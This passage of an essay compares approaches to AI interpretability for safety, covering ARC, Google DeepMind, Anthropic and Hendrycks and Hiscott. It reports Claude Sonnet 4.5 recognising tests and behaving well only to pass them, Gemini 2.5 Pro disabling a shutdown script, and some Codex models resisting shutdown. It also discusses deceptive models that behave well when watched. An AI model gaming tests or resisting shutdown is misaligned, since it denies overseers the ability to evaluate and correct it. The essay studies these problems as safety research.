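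Understanding a network doesn't require passing the safety test either, because a well-understood network may be unsafe. The tent-shaped description of the small "exclusive or" network fully accounts for its output. If an output above 0.9 were harmful, we could work out from the tent that this happens whenever the two inputs add up to between 0.9 and 1.1, or 19 per cent of the time if every pair of inputs between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The network would fail the safety test even though we understand it. To measure understanding, the test should be whether an explanation lets us establish either that the network is safe or that it is unsafe.

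### Who has to understand

ARC doesn't think a person has to understand the network. It expects networks to consist of mathematical structures far too complex for anyone to understand fully, so it wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use. ARC calls the understanding it wants "full" and "algorithmic", and says that almost all other interpretability research aims for a partial, human one.

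ARC has good reasons for this choice. A person who understands only part of a network may miss the part that causes rare harm, whereas an algorithm could take every weight into account. ARC also wants to train systems to have a lower estimated chance of catastrophe. This requires a new estimate each time the weights change, which no human reader could produce.

Others think that a network is understood only if people understand it. De Regt and Dieks define intelligibility by what scientists can do with a theory, so an explanation that no scientist could use would not count as intelligible. Amodei gives a moral and political reason. He expects AI systems to become central to the economy and national security, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He also points out that the law requires some decisions, such as those on mortgages, to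 be explainable. A lender can't meet that requirement with an explanation that only software can use.

There is also a practical reason. People notice things they weren't looking for, whereas an estimator estimates only the quantity it is given, such as how often a detector would flag an action as catastrophic. In the auditing exercise by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, one of the invented biases favoured recipes that contain chocolate. Nobody would have thought to use an estimator to check for chocolate, but a person who sees it in too many recipes may wonder why.

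People who rely on an explanation they can't read also have to trust the algorithm that uses it. They already trust long proofs that a computer has checked, because they understand the checker. An estimator deserves less trust, since later arguments may overturn its estimates. People can compare its estimates with samples for common events, but not for an event with a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>, so their confidence there would have to come from a mathematical theory of why the estimator works.

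ARC's approach would therefore still require people to understand the estimator and the specification, though not the network. That could be enough for the safety test, where the aim is a trustworthy number. It is less satisfactory for the error test, because someone who has to repair a system, or answer for the harm it caused, needs a cause they can describe to other people.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

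Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network, also leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) accepts that the team is, strictly speaking, giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but argues that making AI safe doesn't require it.

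Ambitious work, including the team's own, had progressed disappointingly. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and most techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on agents that use tools. Experiments that remove part of a network are also hard to interpret because other parts compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads did. But newer models behaved in ways that researchers urgently wanted to investigate, and simple methods often worked.

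The team's main example is a set of Anthropic tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and took the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a method called steering to make the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. They found a direction associated with being tested by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted this direction from the activations while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

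The researchers knew very little about how Sonnet 4.5 worked, yet they showed that a safety test had stopped working, and they partly repaired it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple method had proved more effective than complicated ones, including sparse autoencoders.

The result showed that 0 per cent was misleading, but 8 per cent isn't the reliable upper limit that the safety test requires. It could be too low, because steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be too high if the direction included something else that affects misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the misbehaviour the researchers saw. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it.

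To avoid fooling itself, the team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are problems on today's models that have a measurable result and resemble problems the team expects to face with future models. In 2024, it had spent much of its time reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing what a smaller error would make possible. It learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. For example, the team had predicted that a detector built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary detector, but it mostly did no better.

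Some investigations need no access to a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took absolute priority, the model always complied. The same wording did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models, so this explanation may not apply to every model that resists shutdown.

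The team's proxy tasks include weaker versions of two of the three tests. Working out which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour resembles the prediction test, and designing inputs to fool a model resembles the error test. They are weaker because researchers may run the model as often as they like and don't have to account for everything it does.

None of the tasks resembles the safety test. This is partly because the team thinks networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Its successes have come from the clear structure, and it is content to ignore the rest or bound its effects. But researchers can't rule out rare harm if they ignore the messy part, and attempts to prove bounds on its effects have failed even for much smaller networks.

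Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had turned towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That work includes tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and checking a model's activations for misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write down. The team still does some basic research, including on how models generalise.

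Lindsey's reasons include the serious incidents of 2026 and the declining value of models' written reasoning. A company could want help quickly for these reasons even if full understanding were achievable in ten years. Anthropic's decision is therefore weaker evidence against the ambitious goal than Google DeepMind's disappointment after years of trying.

### Studying networks from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a broader case against the field. They argue that AI models are complex systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and that scientists don't study such systems by starting with the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People can't always explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space rather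 than the one beside it.

They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind probably can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte. If so short a description were enough, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary of the main patterns will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

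Their AI Frontiers essay also reviews the field's record. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer, but some hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

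Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which involves looking for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or weakening them. Hendrycks and colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 also changed a pattern across many neurons, so its success supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that useful control doesn't require understanding the mechanism in detail.

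Their argument from size only works against very short explanations. ARC allows an explanation to be as large as the network, and even an explanation meant for people could fill a library if they could find the part they needed. The comparison with weather is also less damaging than it looks, because although forecasters don't follow molecules, their equations use pressure and temperature, which physicists can explain in terms of molecules. Researchers likewise try to use circuits and features to describe a network at a higher level than its weights.

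The point about unusual cases is stronger, but it applies to representation engineering too. A single direction for "honesty" summarises many situations, and researchers mostly find out whether it works in a new one by trying it. Hendrycks and Hiscott show that people can improve models without knowing their mechanisms, but they don't offer a way to show that nothing dangerous remains.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's assessment of the field's record is also slightly out of date. One of their complaints was that neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the neuron studies of late 2026 suggest this is much less common than the field had thought. But those studies have not yet enabled anyone to predict a frontier model's behaviour in unusual cases, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider most important.

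### The case for the ambitious goal

Amodei argues that a model trying to deceive its developers would behave well whenever they were watching. Judging it by its behaviour would be like asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but isn't reliable. He also argues that developers who could see inside a model might be able to block every way of tricking it into giving dangerous help. Today they have to discover these tricks one at a time.

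Amodei hopes for the equivalent of a brain scan for AI models that would be highly likely to find many kinds of problem, from lying to a desire for power. In 2025, he bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. He worried that this might be too slow, because extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

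Amodei's goal is a scan that finds most problems, which is much less than a complete explanation, so Anthropic's recent change of priorities doesn't contradict it. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against him with his own comparison to a brain scan, since a real one shows which regions are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron. Amodei's scan would not pass the safety test either, because a clean result would set no upper limit on the harm from any problem it missed.

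ARC wants more than this. It sees its programme as insurance in case the more practical methods fail. Monitoring, behavioural tests and adjustments to training all rely to some extent on people, or AI systems they trust, recognising bad behaviour. A sufficiently capable model might make that impossible, and then these methods could all fail at about the same time. Steering that works on today's models could easily fail too.

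One of the programme's two bets is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. ARC thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising patterns eventually. That record is encouraging, but it may make the bet look safer than it is, because researchers tend to choose problems that seem explainable, and training doesn't select a network's behaviour that way.

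The riskier assumption is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than producing it through training. ARC's leaders think this is less likely than not to be true, and give the programme about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes their work obsolete. They still think the programme is worth pursuing because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Anyone who expects the practical methods to keep working has much less reason to pursue it.

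Some critics of the pragmatic approach think it will slow science. One critic, replying to Google DeepMind's post, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would be useful, and to consider only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that understanding a model takes more resources than treating it as a black box, so if people judge both by the same practical results, the research that produces the most understanding won't survive.

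Google DeepMind partly agrees. It thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity and that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several. But it expects that too many people will choose such work because they enjoy it, and it thinks even basic research should produce predictions that can fail. This answers the worry about science well, since Newton's theory also made such predictions, but it is less convincing as a reply to ARC. ARC's concern is that success on today's models may be weak evidence about models that are better at hiding problems.

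The understanding needed for safety therefore depends on the harm. If a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of tests once researchers suppress its ability to recognise tests, a rough method can reveal the problem and show whether retraining has helped. If a single failure in a billion uses would be a catastrophe, no amount of success on proxy tasks can show that the risk is low enough. Pragmatic research has done more for the models in use today. Only the ambitious programme aims to show that such a risk is low enough, and it is still a long way from doing so.

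### Evidence that would change minds

Google DeepMind has said it would welcome a complicated method, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, that demonstrably worked on an important task after simpler methods had failed. Finding hidden objectives would be a good task for this test. Researchers could plant objectives in some models, without leaving documents about them in the training data, and give the models to teams that use different methods. The case for studying mechanisms would be much stronger if teams with detailed circuits found 18 out of 20 objectives and teams that used only prompts and steering found 8, and weaker if both groups found 17.

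Simple methods could also fail on their own. If steering failed to reveal misbehaviour in a new model that later misbehaved in real use, relying on partial understanding would look much less safe.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field's funding to depend on its record, so successful predictions about unusual cases should affect their view. Suppose researchers used a mechanism to list in advance a hundred unusual inputs on which a frontier model would fail, and the model failed on ninety of them. That result would be hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations leave out exactly these cases, especially if representation engineering had missed them.

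ARC's bets are easier to test on small networks. An estimate that matched sampling on ARC's trained network with 432 weights would support them, and the same result on a series of larger trained networks would support them much more strongly. If ARC still can't explain simple trained networks after another year or so, its second bet will look unlikely to succeed. Its leaders say that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance they will know within 6 to 12 months.

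Amodei's optimism can be checked against Anthropic's target of detecting most problems by 2027. Researchers can measure how many deliberately planted problems they detect, but success with real incidents would be more convincing. They would have to find warning signs in a model's activations before the next serious failure, when its behaviour in tests and its written reasoning had both looked harmless.
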